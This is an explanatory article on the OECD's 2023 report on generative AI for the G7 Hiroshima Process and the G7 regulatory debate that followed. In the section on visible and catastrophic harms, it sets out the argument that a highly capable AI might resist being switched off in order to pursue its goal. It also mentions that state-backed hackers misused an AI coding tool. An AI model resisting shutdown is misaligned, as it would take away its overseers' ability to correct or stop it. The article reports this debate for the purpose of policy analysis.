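# The OECD's 2023 report on generative AI for the G7 Hiroshima Process

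## How the report was made and what it contains

The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), subtitled *Towards a G7 Common Understanding on Generative AI*, is a 37-page report on the opportunities and risks that G7 governments saw in generative AI in the first half of 2023. Japan, which chaired the G7 that year, sent members a questionnaire and asked the OECD to analyse the answers. The report came out on 7 September 2023, the day the G7's digital ministers met online. Its main importance is that the ministers used the risks and opportunities it identified as the basis for further joint work, which led within two months to voluntary principles and a code of conduct for AI developers.

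The G7 is a forum of seven large industrial democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. A different country chairs the group each year. It has no permanent staff, so it relies on other bodies for analysis, usually the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on digital matters. The OECD studies policy for its member countries (38 in 2023) and sets non-binding standards. It adopted its AI Principles in 2019. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, told Japan SPOTLIGHT in March 2024 that these were the first intergovernmental standards on AI and that the OECD has no formal means of enforcing them.

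The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) also took part in the process. Justin Trudeau of Canada and Emmanuel Macron of France conceived it during their G7 presidencies of 2018 and 2019, according to *Approaches to AI Regulation and Global Governance*, a set of slides by Sheehan's predecessor at the OECD (Wyckoff, 2023). GPAI started in 2020 with its secretariat at the OECD and had 29 members by 2023. It has since combined with the OECD countries' own AI work in a single partnership, still called GPAI, according to the *AI Risk & Accountability* page on the OECD's policy site.

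The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) defines generative AI as AI systems that can create new content, including text, images, audio and video, usually in response to a prompt. The best-known example in 2023 was ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. It gained a million users in five days. Developers train a foundation model on large amounts of data and can then adapt it to many tasks. Many generative systems run on foundation models, but Google's BERT, one of the OECD's examples of a foundation model, is used mostly to analyse text, not to write it. G7 ministers used the looser phrase "advanced AI systems" to refer to both generative AI and foundation models.

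### From Takasaki to publication

The G7's digital and technology ministers asked for a stocktaking before the leaders did. They met in Takasaki, in Japan's Gunma prefecture, on 29 and 30 April 2023. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they recognised a need to take stock "in the near term" of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI, and announced plans for G7 discussions about it. They also outlined separate roles for the OECD, which would consider the impact of policy developments, and GPAI, which would run practical projects.

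Three weeks later the leaders took over most of that passage. At a working lunch in Hiroshima on 19 May they agreed that ministers should discuss generative AI promptly, under the name "Hiroshima AI Process", and report back within the year, according to the summary in Japan's Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023). Paragraph 38 of their communiqué, dated 20 May, gave ministers the formal task of setting up the process through a G7 working group, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. It named five topics that the discussions could include:

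- governance
- the protection of intellectual property rights, including copyright
- the promotion of transparency
- the response to foreign information manipulation, including disinformation (false content that people spread in order to deceive)
- the responsible use of generative AI

All five topics had been in the Takasaki declaration, but the leaders changed the wording in two places. They described the need to take stock as immediate. They also changed the ministers' phrase about disinformation "including foreign information manipulation", putting foreign manipulation first and treating disinformation as part of it, which made the topic sound more like a security issue. The list was never meant to be complete. It leaves out privacy, which appears elsewhere in the same paragraph and was later one of the concerns that members raised most often.

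The leaders only encouraged the OECD and similar bodies to consider analysing the effects of new policies, which could have led to a quite different report. Neither text asked for a questionnaire. The report's form was settled in the weeks after the summit. The fullest account of those weeks is in 上河辺's *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, a survey of international rule-making on AI for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC.

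Japan's communications ministry, working with the Digital Agency and the economy ministry, set up the working group on 30 May. Its members were the national representatives who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting. They met on 31 May and 5 July. In June, Japan circulated the questionnaire and asked the OECD for the analysis. On 4 July, Wyckoff told a conference that the OECD was helping the G7 to outline "a common vision on generative AI", which would be made public by the end of the year. He added that the analysis could also inform the review of the OECD's AI Principles planned for 2024.

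The OECD Secretariat drafted the report in July and August, "based on input from" the working group, according to the 7 September statement by the digital ministers of the G7 (2023). The report is therefore a staff analysis of what governments had written, and the ministers did not present it as a text negotiated among members. It is not clear from either the statement or the account by 上河辺 how far members could correct or soften the draft.

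The OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation published the report in English and French on 7 September, less than sixteen weeks after the leaders' communiqué. The ministers met by video link for an hour that day, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They attached the report to their statement as its only annex.

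### The questionnaire

The OECD describes the exercise as "a questionnaire to G7 members", so the respondents were governments. Canada's privacy commissioner, in remarks available on openparliament.ca, likewise said the OECD had "canvassed all of the G7 digital and tech ministers", although Japan sent out the questions. Companies, researchers and civil society groups did not answer the questionnaire, but the ministers wrote in September that they planned to seek those groups' views in later work.

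The number of respondents is less clear. The European Union took part in the process, and the Japanese ministry lists it among the "G7 countries and regions" at the September meeting. But 上河辺 writes that Japan distributed the questionnaire to the G7 countries, and names the EU separately from them when describing that meeting. It is unclear from these accounts whether the EU returned its own answers as an eighth respondent. The difference matters because, with so few respondents, each reply accounts for 12 to 14 percentage points of any share, and "most respondents" may mean as few as four or five.

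The questions members were asked have to be inferred from what the OECD and others later reported. They must have covered both the risks and the opportunities of generative AI, since the summaries give results for both. Members could also suggest joint projects, as the G7 ministers refer to activities "identified by G7 members" in the report, including research on telling AI-generated falsehoods apart from other content. It is not established how the questions were worded, or whether members wrote freely, ticked items on a prepared list or ranked them.

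That last gap limits what one can conclude from the agreement the OECD found. The agreement is much better evidence of a shared view if members raised the same risks unprompted than if they chose them from a list. A list that Japan based on the leaders' five topics would have included disinformation and intellectual property from the start, so it would be no great surprise that members chose them. The commissioner's phrase "top risks" suggests some kind of ranking, but the OECD could have produced one by counting how many members mentioned each risk.

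The published summaries also pool the answers. 上河辺 reports what "all respondents" and "most respondents" named, and the OECD's 2024 chapter describes what G7 members saw "unanimously". Neither links an answer to a particular government. The report itself may do so in places, particularly where it covers national policies, but the summaries don't show, for example, whether France worried about copyright more than the United States did.

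### The overview and its figures

According to 上河辺, the report has two main chapters. The first traces the development of generative AI using the OECD's own data, and the second analyses the answers to the questionnaire. The OECD describes the overview as brief and says it covers changes over time and differences between countries. The figures in the first chapter do not depend on what governments think of generative AI, while the second chapter records opinions and plans.

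Global venture capital investment in generative AI was about USD 12 billion in the first half of 2023, according to Audrey Plonk, deputy director of the directorate that issued the report. Venture capital is money invested in young companies in exchange for part ownership. Plonk gave the estimate in an interview published as the Capgemini Research Institute's *Towards an Equitable Global Digital Transformation* (2024). She took it from OECD.AI, the OECD's online policy observatory, which uses data from the firm Preqin.

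The OECD later published figures for whole years, and they help to put that number in proportion.

| Period | Venture capital in generative AI start-ups |
|---|---|
| 2022 | USD 1.3 billion |
| First half of 2023 | about USD 12 billion |
| 2023 | USD 17.8 billion |

Over the same two years generative AI went from 1% of all venture capital in AI to 18.2%. Part of that jump in share came from a shrinking total, since investment in AI start-ups of every kind had fallen from USD 213 billion in 2021 to USD 98 billion in 2023. Most of the rise in the generative AI figure, though, came from a single deal. The OECD attributes the growth largely to Microsoft's investment of USD 10 billion in OpenAI, and cites its G7 report on the point. (It is a slightly odd item to count as venture capital, given that the investor is one of the largest companies in the world.)

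Microsoft announced that investment in January 2023, so it probably accounts for most of the half-year figure of USD 12 billion too. Without it, the first half of 2023 comes to about USD 2 billion and the whole year to USD 7.8 billion, which is still six times the amount for 2022. This calculation assumes that the OECD counted the entire investment in the first half and used the same method both times, neither of which is certain. If it is roughly right, investors other than Microsoft put in more money after the period the report covers than during it. The half-year figure was therefore a poor guide to how widely investment was spread, though it was a fair sign that large sums were being invested.

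In the overview, the OECD also notes that early efforts to track AI incidents found a steep increase since 2022 in press reports of incidents and hazards involving generative AI, again citing its G7 report. Hazards are events that could plausibly have led to harm, so the count includes events that hurt no person or organisation.

The source of such data was still being built in mid-2023. That July, Wyckoff showed a chart of incidents involving AI in general, which began in January 2014 and rose towards the spring of 2023. He credited it to a "forthcoming" AI Incidents Monitor, which the OECD launched in November 2023, two months after the G7 report. Sheehan told Japan SPOTLIGHT that the monitor uses AI and other tools to search reliable news sources, then groups articles about the same incident. When the OECD published an updated chart in 2024, it warned that results might differ from earlier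 analysis because it had changed how it grouped the articles. Both charts show the steep rise, but their exact levels should not be compared.

A more basic problem, which better grouping would not fix, is that after ChatGPT launched, millions more people were using generative AI and many more journalists were writing about it. Either change would push up the number of reported incidents even if the technology had become no more dangerous to any one user. The series is decent evidence that governments were reading about more problems in the months before they answered the questionnaire, but weaker evidence of how fast harm was growing.

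The OECD cautioned that the report and the answers are "a snapshot in time", indicative of trends in the first half of 2023 in a field that was changing quickly. The data series stop around the middle of the year, and the investment figures show how much the second half could change the picture. Members replied in June, about seven months after most of their citizens could first have tried ChatGPT and before the G7 had its own principles on the subject. By November, 28 governments and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in the United Kingdom, warning of possible "catastrophic harm" from the most capable models, and a questionnaire sent out that month might well have drawn different answers.

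The OECD has not always followed its own caution. In its 2024 chapter, it reports in the present tense that G7 members "see" certain risks as major threats, but it relies on what they wrote in June 2023.

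## The risks and opportunities that G7 members named

Every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion that comes with it as a risk of generative AI, according to 上河辺. Most also named infringement of intellectual property and threats to privacy. That autumn, Canada's privacy commissioner gave a longer list, in order, according to openparliament.ca: disinformation and misinformation (false content that people spread without meaning to deceive), copyright, privacy, and "exaggerated biases and discrimination". Neither these accounts nor the OECD's 2024 chapter gives the number of members that named each risk. The OECD chapter calls the first three risks "major threats" in the near term.

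### The leading risks

Generative AI can help people deceive others by making new images or video from a written prompt, or convincing audio in someone's voice from a short recording. The OECD's chapter cites research that found no reliable way to detect such content, even with watermarks, which are marks that developers build into a system's output. In May 2023, shortly before the governments answered, a fake picture of smoke over the Pentagon briefly pushed down US share prices, as Malgieri and Kamath recount in *Generative AI* (2023), a report for the think tank CERRE. They also warned that 2024 could be a "watershed year", with elections expected in the United States and the United Kingdom and for the European Parliament. Models also state falsehoods that nobody intended, because they can produce a convincing wrong answer when their training data lack the right one, as the OECD's *Risks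 and Unknowns* explains.

Intellectual property problems begin with training, because developers collect enormous amounts of material from the internet, much of it under copyright and often without the owners' permission. A model's output may also infringe a copyright, patent or trademark, and its ownership may be unclear. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that creators were already in court with developers over these issues when the leaders met in Hiroshima. Members could share these concerns but want different remedies. For instance, Japanese law already allowed developers to train on protected works, while EU law let rights holders opt out of commercial use.

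The same mass collection brings in personal data about people who never agreed to it. EU data protection law also requires anyone who automates decisions about people to give those people "meaningful information about the logic involved", which is hard to do with a neural network whose workings its own developers can't follow. Regulators had begun to act before members filled in the questionnaire. Italy had banned ChatGPT earlier that year, and its data protection authority asked OpenAI to expand its privacy policy and show it to users before they signed up, according to *The Social Impact of Generative AI* (2024). On 2 June Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI about collecting sensitive personal data and the need to tell people how it would use their data. The G7's data protection authorities said in a joint statement on 21 June that developers and providers must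 obey existing law.

Bias also comes largely from training data, since models reproduce the prejudices in that data. The OECD gives the example of image tools that produced sexualised pictures of women but showed men as professionals. When the ministers met in September, their list of shared concerns went beyond the four risks the commissioner named to include transparency, security and safety, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's summary of the meeting, *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要*.

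### The opportunities

Members agreed more closely about what they hoped for. The OECD reports that they unanimously counted three things among the greatest opportunities of AI worldwide, including for emerging and developing economies:

- productivity gains
- innovation and entrepreneurship
- solutions to global challenges

G7 members also stressed that generative AI might help with health care, the climate crisis and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The G7 ministers repeated most of this in September, naming health care and climate.

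It isn't surprising that governments agreed on these opportunities. "Solutions to global challenges" is so broad that it would be odd to leave out, and choosing it commits nobody to anything. The claim about productivity is more specific, and the OECD supports it with forecasts, including Goldman Sachs's estimate that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. Such forecasts were about the best evidence available in 2023, but they are uncertain.

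Job losses do not appear among the leading risks in any of these accounts. This is a little odd, because members had high hopes for productivity, and firms can become more productive by doing the same work with fewer people. The OECD's own chapter warns that advanced AI could displace highly skilled professionals such as programmers, lawyers and doctors. Some members may have named this risk too, but too few for the summaries to include it.

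### What a count of answers measures

G7 members probably chose their top five risks and top five opportunities from drop-down lists. The OECD used this format in a questionnaire it sent in December 2023 to delegates from the wider group of countries that have adopted its AI Principles, who answered for their country or region. According to a report to the OECD Council (OECD, 2024), the questions about risks and opportunities were drawn from the G7 questionnaire, though the OECD may have changed them.

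When respondents each choose five items from a list, a fair amount of agreement can arise by chance. For illustration, if eight respondents each chose five of ten risks at random, any given risk would have a 36% chance of being named by at least five of them. On average, three or four of the ten risks would get a majority even if the respondents shared no views. The chance that all eight would choose a given risk is much smaller, at 1 in 256. If the real list was anything like this, the unanimous result for disinformation is good evidence of a shared concern, but the results for intellectual property and privacy are weaker evidence than "most respondents" suggests. A longer list would make accidental majorities rarer.

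The responses show how widely seven or eight governments share a concern, but even a unanimous answer doesn't measure how likely or severe the harm is. In an invented example, all eight respondents select a flood of fake product reviews, and three select a cyberattack that blacks out a country for a week. The fake reviews are certain to appear and cost USD 10 million a year. The blackout has a 2% chance of happening in any year and would cost USD 50 billion, so its expected cost is USD 1 billion a year, a hundred times that of the reviews. The five respondents who left out the blackout may still have thought it important, since each could make only five choices.

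The number of governments that chose a risk doesn't measure how worried they were about it. If members simply ticked five boxes, a government that cared about privacy above all else counted the same as one that added it last. Canada's privacy commissioner nevertheless treated the count as a measure of worry on 25 October 2023, saying that disinformation was what had worried G7 ministers "most about AI" and that privacy's third place underscored how important it was to protect it (openparliament.ca, 2023). The commissioner had good reasons to want privacy protected that don't depend on the ranking, including the regulators' actions that spring and summer.

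The December answers also suggest that the ranking of risks was not very stable. Most respondents in the wider group chose each of cybersecurity threats, disinformation, bias and discrimination, and risks to safety as a main risk. The OECD does not mention intellectual property or privacy among the risks that most of them chose. The opportunities hardly changed, with productivity first, followed closely by health care and by innovation and entrepreneurship. However, the OECD counted seventeen respondents for opportunities and only seven for risks (possibly a misprint, since both questions were in the same questionnaire), so the list could be reordered if one or two governments changed their answers.

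### Visible harms and catastrophic ones

The G7 members' list of risks, headed by disinformation, copyright and privacy, was bound to be controversial in 2023. Malgieri and Kamath describe a perceived split between people, mainly in the technology industry, who stressed "existential risk" (a threat to humanity's survival) and scholars and activists who stressed immediate dangers to democracy and human rights.

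One argument for putting visible harms first is that fake images and scraped personal data already existed, so governments could study them and apply existing laws. The most extreme scenarios usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for machines that match or exceed human intelligence across a wide range of tasks. According to the OECD's chapter, many experts regard talk of AGI as a distraction from the risks of existing systems, and some doubt that the problem can be defined well enough yet to work on.

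The opposing argument is that a list like the G7's underrates both the misuse of very capable systems and the loss of human control over them. The concern about control rests on a problem that developers had already met on a small scale, in which a system pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. For example, software told to increase engagement on social media can promote extreme views. Experts who worry about loss of control think a far more capable system might resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off. Many of them also believe that no sufficiently robust methods exist for alignment, which means making a system's behaviour match what people want. If they are right, waiting for visible harm is a bad rule, since people might not be able to undo the first serious case. Misuse requires only an attacker with a capable system, which need not be AGI.

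It is unclear whether the questionnaire listed these dangers as options, because the OECD's report to its Council does not print the full list, even for the December version. The December list did include "risks to safety", which could cover many dangers. When asked about policy priorities, respondents also rated the alignment of AI systems with human values as important, behind governance, responsible use and the safety of people. Three countries added risks of their own: threats to security, damage to social cohesion, and threats to human rights and democratic processes. None of them added loss of control, which is weak evidence that the governments in the wider group did not regard it as a leading risk. The evidence is weaker still for the G7 members, who had answered six months earlier and may have had a different list.

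The OECD knew about the issue. In notes from a workshop for an initiative on "Emerging Global Existential Risks", the OECD (2023) describes asking leading AI technologists about the dangers of future systems. In August 2023, while its staff were drafting the G7 report, it began surveying its Expert Group on AI Futures, whose co-chairs included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning about loss of control.

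This survey was much better suited to comparing harms. Its 131 items included 43 risks, and experts scored each one from 0 to 10 for how important it was that governments focus on it, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024). They were told to weigh both the size of the possible impact and its probability, which a simple count doesn't measure. They also scored how much like-minded governments could do about each item over the next 10 to 20 years. The OECD calculated how far the experts disagreed as well, since an average score of 5 may mean that everyone chose 5 or that half chose 0 and half chose 10.

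Some respondents rated loss of control among the most important risks, while others rated it among the least important. They agreed more about a closely related problem, the lack of robust alignment methods, which they ranked among the most important future risks. Many of the experts therefore seem to have accepted that alignment was unsolved, but not that humans would lose control as a result.

In their September 2023 discussion, the experts didn't agree on how much priority to give safety. One wanted debates about AI's broad effects on society to come before narrower safety questions, and pointed out that countries of the Global South have different needs. Another agreed that governance was the final goal but saw work on safety as a necessary step towards it. Some suspected that the survey favoured familiar ideas, and thought safety had scored well partly because it is easy to grasp. The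 G7 answers could have a similar bias towards disinformation and copyright, which were already familiar.

The two lists differ partly because the OECD describes the G7's leading risks as near-term threats but asked the experts about the future, so they can both be reasonable. They still compete for officials' attention, and there were complaints from both sides. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a review of AI risks that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, Ireland's panel member Ciarán Seoighe put on record that the tone was "excessively negative". Seoighe also asked for more on generative AI's effects on the information ecosystem, education and democracy, which were much closer to the G7's concerns.

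By 2024 the Expert Group had cut its list of risks from 43 to 38 and was choosing ten priorities, according to the OECD's (2024) summary of the group's fifth meeting. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published that November, includes disinformation among the ten priorities. It also includes increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks, concentration of power and incidents in critical systems, none of which is among the G7's four leading risks.

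### The named risks since 2023

All members agreed that disinformation was a risk, but it is the hardest of the named risks to assess. Convincing fakes have become much easier to make, but it is less clear how often they change what people believe or how they vote. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the full version of the review that Seoighe had criticised, found only limited evidence on how common or effective AI-assisted attempts to manipulate public opinion were. It treats harm to individuals from fake content separately. A pornographic fake, for example, harms the person whose face it shows whether or not anyone believes it is real.

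The worry about copyright has proved well founded, at least in that some creators had valuable claims. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal judge ruled that training a model on lawfully purchased books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, then agreed to settle the case for USD 1.5 billion. The ruling was one trial judge's decision, so it left open the wider question of when developers need permission to train on protected work.

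AI-assisted cyberattacks are the clearest example of a concern that has grown. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected attackers of every skill level to benefit, notably in social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Up to 2025, it expected AI mainly to improve tactics they already used. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The AI carried out most of the operation, according to Anthropic. The campaign was some way from catastrophic, but it supports the view that G7 members gave too little weight to misuse when they named the leading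 risks.

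## Binding law or flexible guidance: where members' policies differed

According to the OECD's policy site, the report also covers what G7 governments were doing to fill policy gaps. The public summaries leave out members' answers on that subject, and on joint action they mention little beyond the projects that ministers took up in September. Members' own documents from 2023 are therefore the best guide to what they had done or planned. They show that the governments shared most of their goals but disagreed about how much to put into law.

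The disagreement was already visible at Takasaki in April. Asia News Network (2023) reported that officials considered calling for common standards for assessing AI models, but the phrase was left out of the final declaration. Drafts that the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper obtained in mid-April had also mentioned consistent AI rules as a G7 aim. The ministers instead backed "risk-based" regulation that would "preserve an open and enabling environment", and accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", according to Sawt Beirut International's *G7 should adopt risk-based AI regulation, ministers say*. Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission took this as a sign that the EU was "definitely not alone". That was a generous reading, since "risk-based" can describe either a law with graded duties or voluntary advice that companies take more care with riskier systems.

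### Positions in mid-2023

No G7 member had a general AI law in force when Japan sent out the questionnaire, so members were mostly divided over plans.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument in mid-2023 | Force on companies |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, including France, Germany and Italy | AI Act, proposed in April 2021 | Binding once adopted |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, proposed in June 2022 | Binding once adopted |
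| United Kingdom | White paper of March 2023 | Principles for existing regulators to apply |
| United States | Company commitments of July 2023 | Voluntary |
| Japan | Government guidelines | Voluntary |

The AI Act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and most other uses carry few duties or none. In May 2023, members of the European Parliament took "a first step" towards the law, RTÉ reported. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June, adding duties for foundation models, and then began negotiating with the member states.

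Canada's bill would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, a term that later regulations would define. Fines for the worst offences would have been up to CAD 25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater. The government did not expect the rules to apply before 2025, and in September 2023 it offered companies a voluntary code for generative AI in the meantime.

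The British white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. The government chose not to write the principles into law at first. It also promoted "sandboxes", where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

In the United States, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House on 21 July that they would develop ways to mark AI-generated content and have outside experts test their models before release. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a model. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the ones already on the market.

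Japan called for "agile or flexible governance". In July 2023, for example, its education ministry issued provisional guidelines on generative AI in schools, which it planned to revise as the technology and the Hiroshima process developed, according to 上河辺. A government council was also working on guidelines for business, and its September outline had separate parts for those who develop algorithms, train models, build systems, offer services and use AI at work.

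The OECD's 2024 chapter divides these members differently. It classes Canada and the EU as cross-sectoral, with one set of rules for the whole economy, and the United Kingdom and the United States as more sectoral. A sectoral rule can be as binding as a general one, so the United States had more binding law than the table might suggest.

### Duties before evidence of harm

Supporters of binding law want companies to check for harm before they sell a product, as makers of medicines and machinery must. The people most at risk from an AI system often didn't choose to use it. A job applicant rejected by hiring software because of biased training data will rarely find out why, so a regulator that relies on complaints may take a long time to learn of the problem. The OECD's chapter also warns that slow regulation of generative AI could harm the quality of online information in ways that are difficult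 or impossible to repair. And because the AI Act bases companies' duties on how a system is used, its supporters could argue that these protections would cost most companies little.

Supporters of flexible guidance reply that legislators have to guess which harms to prevent, and that the AI Act is the best evidence that they can guess badly. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted systems by their intended use, but a general chatbot has no single intended use. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the draft, and legislators had to work out further duties partway through the process. The British white paper made the related point that a chatbot that sorts customer queries for a clothes shop doesn't need the same rules as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. A medical regulator is probably better placed to judge the second case than legislators writing a general law.

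Guidance is also quicker to write. In October 2023 the AI Act negotiations were "progressing slowly" while G7 ministers already had draft guidelines for generative AI, according to Table.Media's *G7 ministers agree on guidelines for generative AI* (2023). A timeline from the Washington think tank CSIS (2025) shows that Japan published its business guidelines in April 2024 and revised them in March 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models (roughly, foundation models) began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the Act's first draft. The comparison is somewhat unfair to binding law, because governments can write rules faster when compliance is voluntary.

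EU members also disagreed with each other about binding rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, all G7 members, jointly opposed such rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany hoped to compete with the American developers. The three governments mostly lost. The final Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act lets the Commission enforce these duties with fines from August 2026.

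In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses by up to sixteen months from their original date of August 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. This supports the case for flexible guidance, since companies struggle to meet a duty to test when nobody has agreed how to test. But the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators had added late and in a hurry, started on time.

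Canada's bill was still in committee when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, which ended it, and the government had not reintroduced it by the end of that year. Canadian companies were left with the voluntary code that was meant to apply until the law took effect.

### Promises without penalties

The White House secured the commitments less than three months after it called the heads of leading AI companies to a meeting in May 2023. Congress probably could not have passed a law that quickly, and might not have passed one at all. The companies agreed to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so both sides presented them as a temporary measure until binding rules arrived. The commitments also had a little legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive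 the public, which may include breaking a public promise.

Competition is the main reason to doubt such promises. A company that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a sincere company is under pressure to cut corners if it thinks its rivals will. A law removes some of that pressure by binding everyone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate panel in May 2023 that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" as models became more powerful, as RTÉ reported. (Altman was not a neutral witness, because an established company can usually afford to comply with rules more easily than a new one.)

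In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored the public conduct of sixteen companies against the commitments, including some companies that had signed later. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. The study relied on what companies disclosed, and companies have good reason to keep security details private, so the scores don't prove that they broke their commitments. The low scores are better evidence that outsiders could not check whether companies were protecting model weights as promised, which is a serious weakness in an arrangement that depends on public trust.

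The OECD's survey of its Expert Group on AI Futures gives some support to binding rules. The experts agreed that the most important solutions included liability rules for harm caused by AI, bans on certain uses, and controls on the training and release of high-risk models. They agreed less about international declarations on the risks of AGI and about moratoriums, so the results support enforceable but fairly moderate rules.

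Congress has not turned American AI companies' voluntary commitments into a general statute. President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report on them, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. States have begun to regulate AI themselves. California, for instance, passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, so the American dispute is now partly about which level of government may regulate.

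A new British government said in July 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful AI models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that in effect keeps its flexible approach. Under the law, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate misuse and give advice, but there are no fines.

The EU uses a voluntary code to spell out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, but the Act still requires it to show by other means that it complies. A company that declined to join the White House commitments faced no similar requirement.

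### The law already in force

Privacy regulators thought the debate about new laws was drawing attention away from existing ones. In their *Statement on Generative AI* (2023), the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities wrote that "current law applies to generative AI products and uses", even while governments worked on new rules. They wanted developers to have a legal basis for training on personal data and to guard against attackers extracting it from a finished model. They also wanted people to be able to see, correct and erase information about themselves.

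Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, made the same case at a conference with other G7 regulators, saying "AI is not a law-free zone," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Japan Privacy Symposium*. By then, Canada's federal and provincial privacy commissioners had opened a joint investigation into ChatGPT, and Italy had lifted its ban after OpenAI improved transparency and users' rights. Both countries used binding law on generative AI well before either had a new AI statute, and an official of the supposedly hands-off United States was warning companies about enforcement.

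The regulators were right, but existing law leaves large gaps. Privacy law protects personal data, so it does little about a fake picture of an explosion with nobody in it. Some of the rights it grants are also hard to apply to a trained model. A company can delete a person's record from a database fairly easily, but it can't easily find and remove what the model learned from it. Enforcement can also be slow. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI EUR 15 million in December 2024, almost 21 months after its first order, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

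### Different rules in one market

The G7 responded to these differences by seeking "interoperability", which means making national rules compatible enough for a company to reuse its compliance work. For example, a developer might submit the same risk assessment in both the EU and Japan. At Hiroshima, the leaders accepted that their approaches might differ but wanted technical standards to reflect "shared democratic values", according to Global Government Forum's *G7 leaders ‘take stock’ of AI amid calls for shared governance standards*.

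The OECD's definition of an AI system informed the one in the AI Act, which helps companies work out which of their products the rules cover. Jerry Sheehan of the OECD argued that voluntary reporting by companies can also "reduce regulatory fragmentation", in Reuters' *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The OECD runs the reporting scheme, so it has an interest in the claim, but common forms and definitions plausibly save companies some work.

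Shared forms don't help much when one country allows what another restricts. The OECD's chapter warns that differences over high-risk uses could create loopholes and encourage companies to seek out the weakest rules. Copyright is harder still, because Japanese law may permit training on works whose owners have opted out under EU law. A recital in the AI Act (part of the explanatory text before its articles) states that anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU should respect those opt-outs, wherever the training took place. No shared form can reconcile the two positions. A developer can follow the stricter rule everywhere, train a separate model for Europe, or stay out of the European market. Meta withheld one of its models from the EU in July 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, though it mainly objected to the EU's existing privacy law.

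## The ministers' statement of 7 September 2023 and what followed

Takeaki Matsumoto, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, chaired the online meeting, which ran from 8 to 9 p.m. Tokyo time. Officials had presumably agreed on nearly all of the statement in the working group, since an hour is too short for eight delegations to negotiate a text of several pages. Japan's Cabinet Office described the statement as an interim result.

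In it, the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed four things to present to their leaders:

- the OECD's report on generative AI
- work towards guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, including developers, deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) and users
- a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems
- joint projects to support responsible AI tools and practices

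Only the report was finished. The ministers promised to do the remaining work, with the overall framework due by the end of the year.

The statement is a political commitment that no parliament ratified and no court can enforce against a government or a company. Most of its promises were to write further texts. The G7 kept those promises on time, but they created no duties for OpenAI or Google.

### The ten draft principles

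The ministers listed ten principles for developers that the final version "could include". Under the two about testing, developers would take safety measures and consider the risks to society before releasing a system. After release they would try to find and fix vulnerabilities, since millions of users will discover weaknesses that a few testers missed. The ministers did not specify any tests or say who should carry them out.

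Three more items cover disclosure. Developers would publish what their models can and can't do, and which uses are appropriate. They would share information with governments, researchers, civil society and each other. They would disclose their plans for managing risk, including privacy policies. A hospital choosing a chatbot could then look up whether the developer advises against using it for diagnosis.

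Developers would invest in security against hackers and "insider threats", such as an employee who copies a model and sells it. They would also use watermarks or other techniques to let people identify AI-generated content.

Under the last three principles, developers would give priority to research on reducing social, environmental and safety risks, and to systems that help with problems in areas such as climate change, health and education. They would also help develop international technical standards and follow them.

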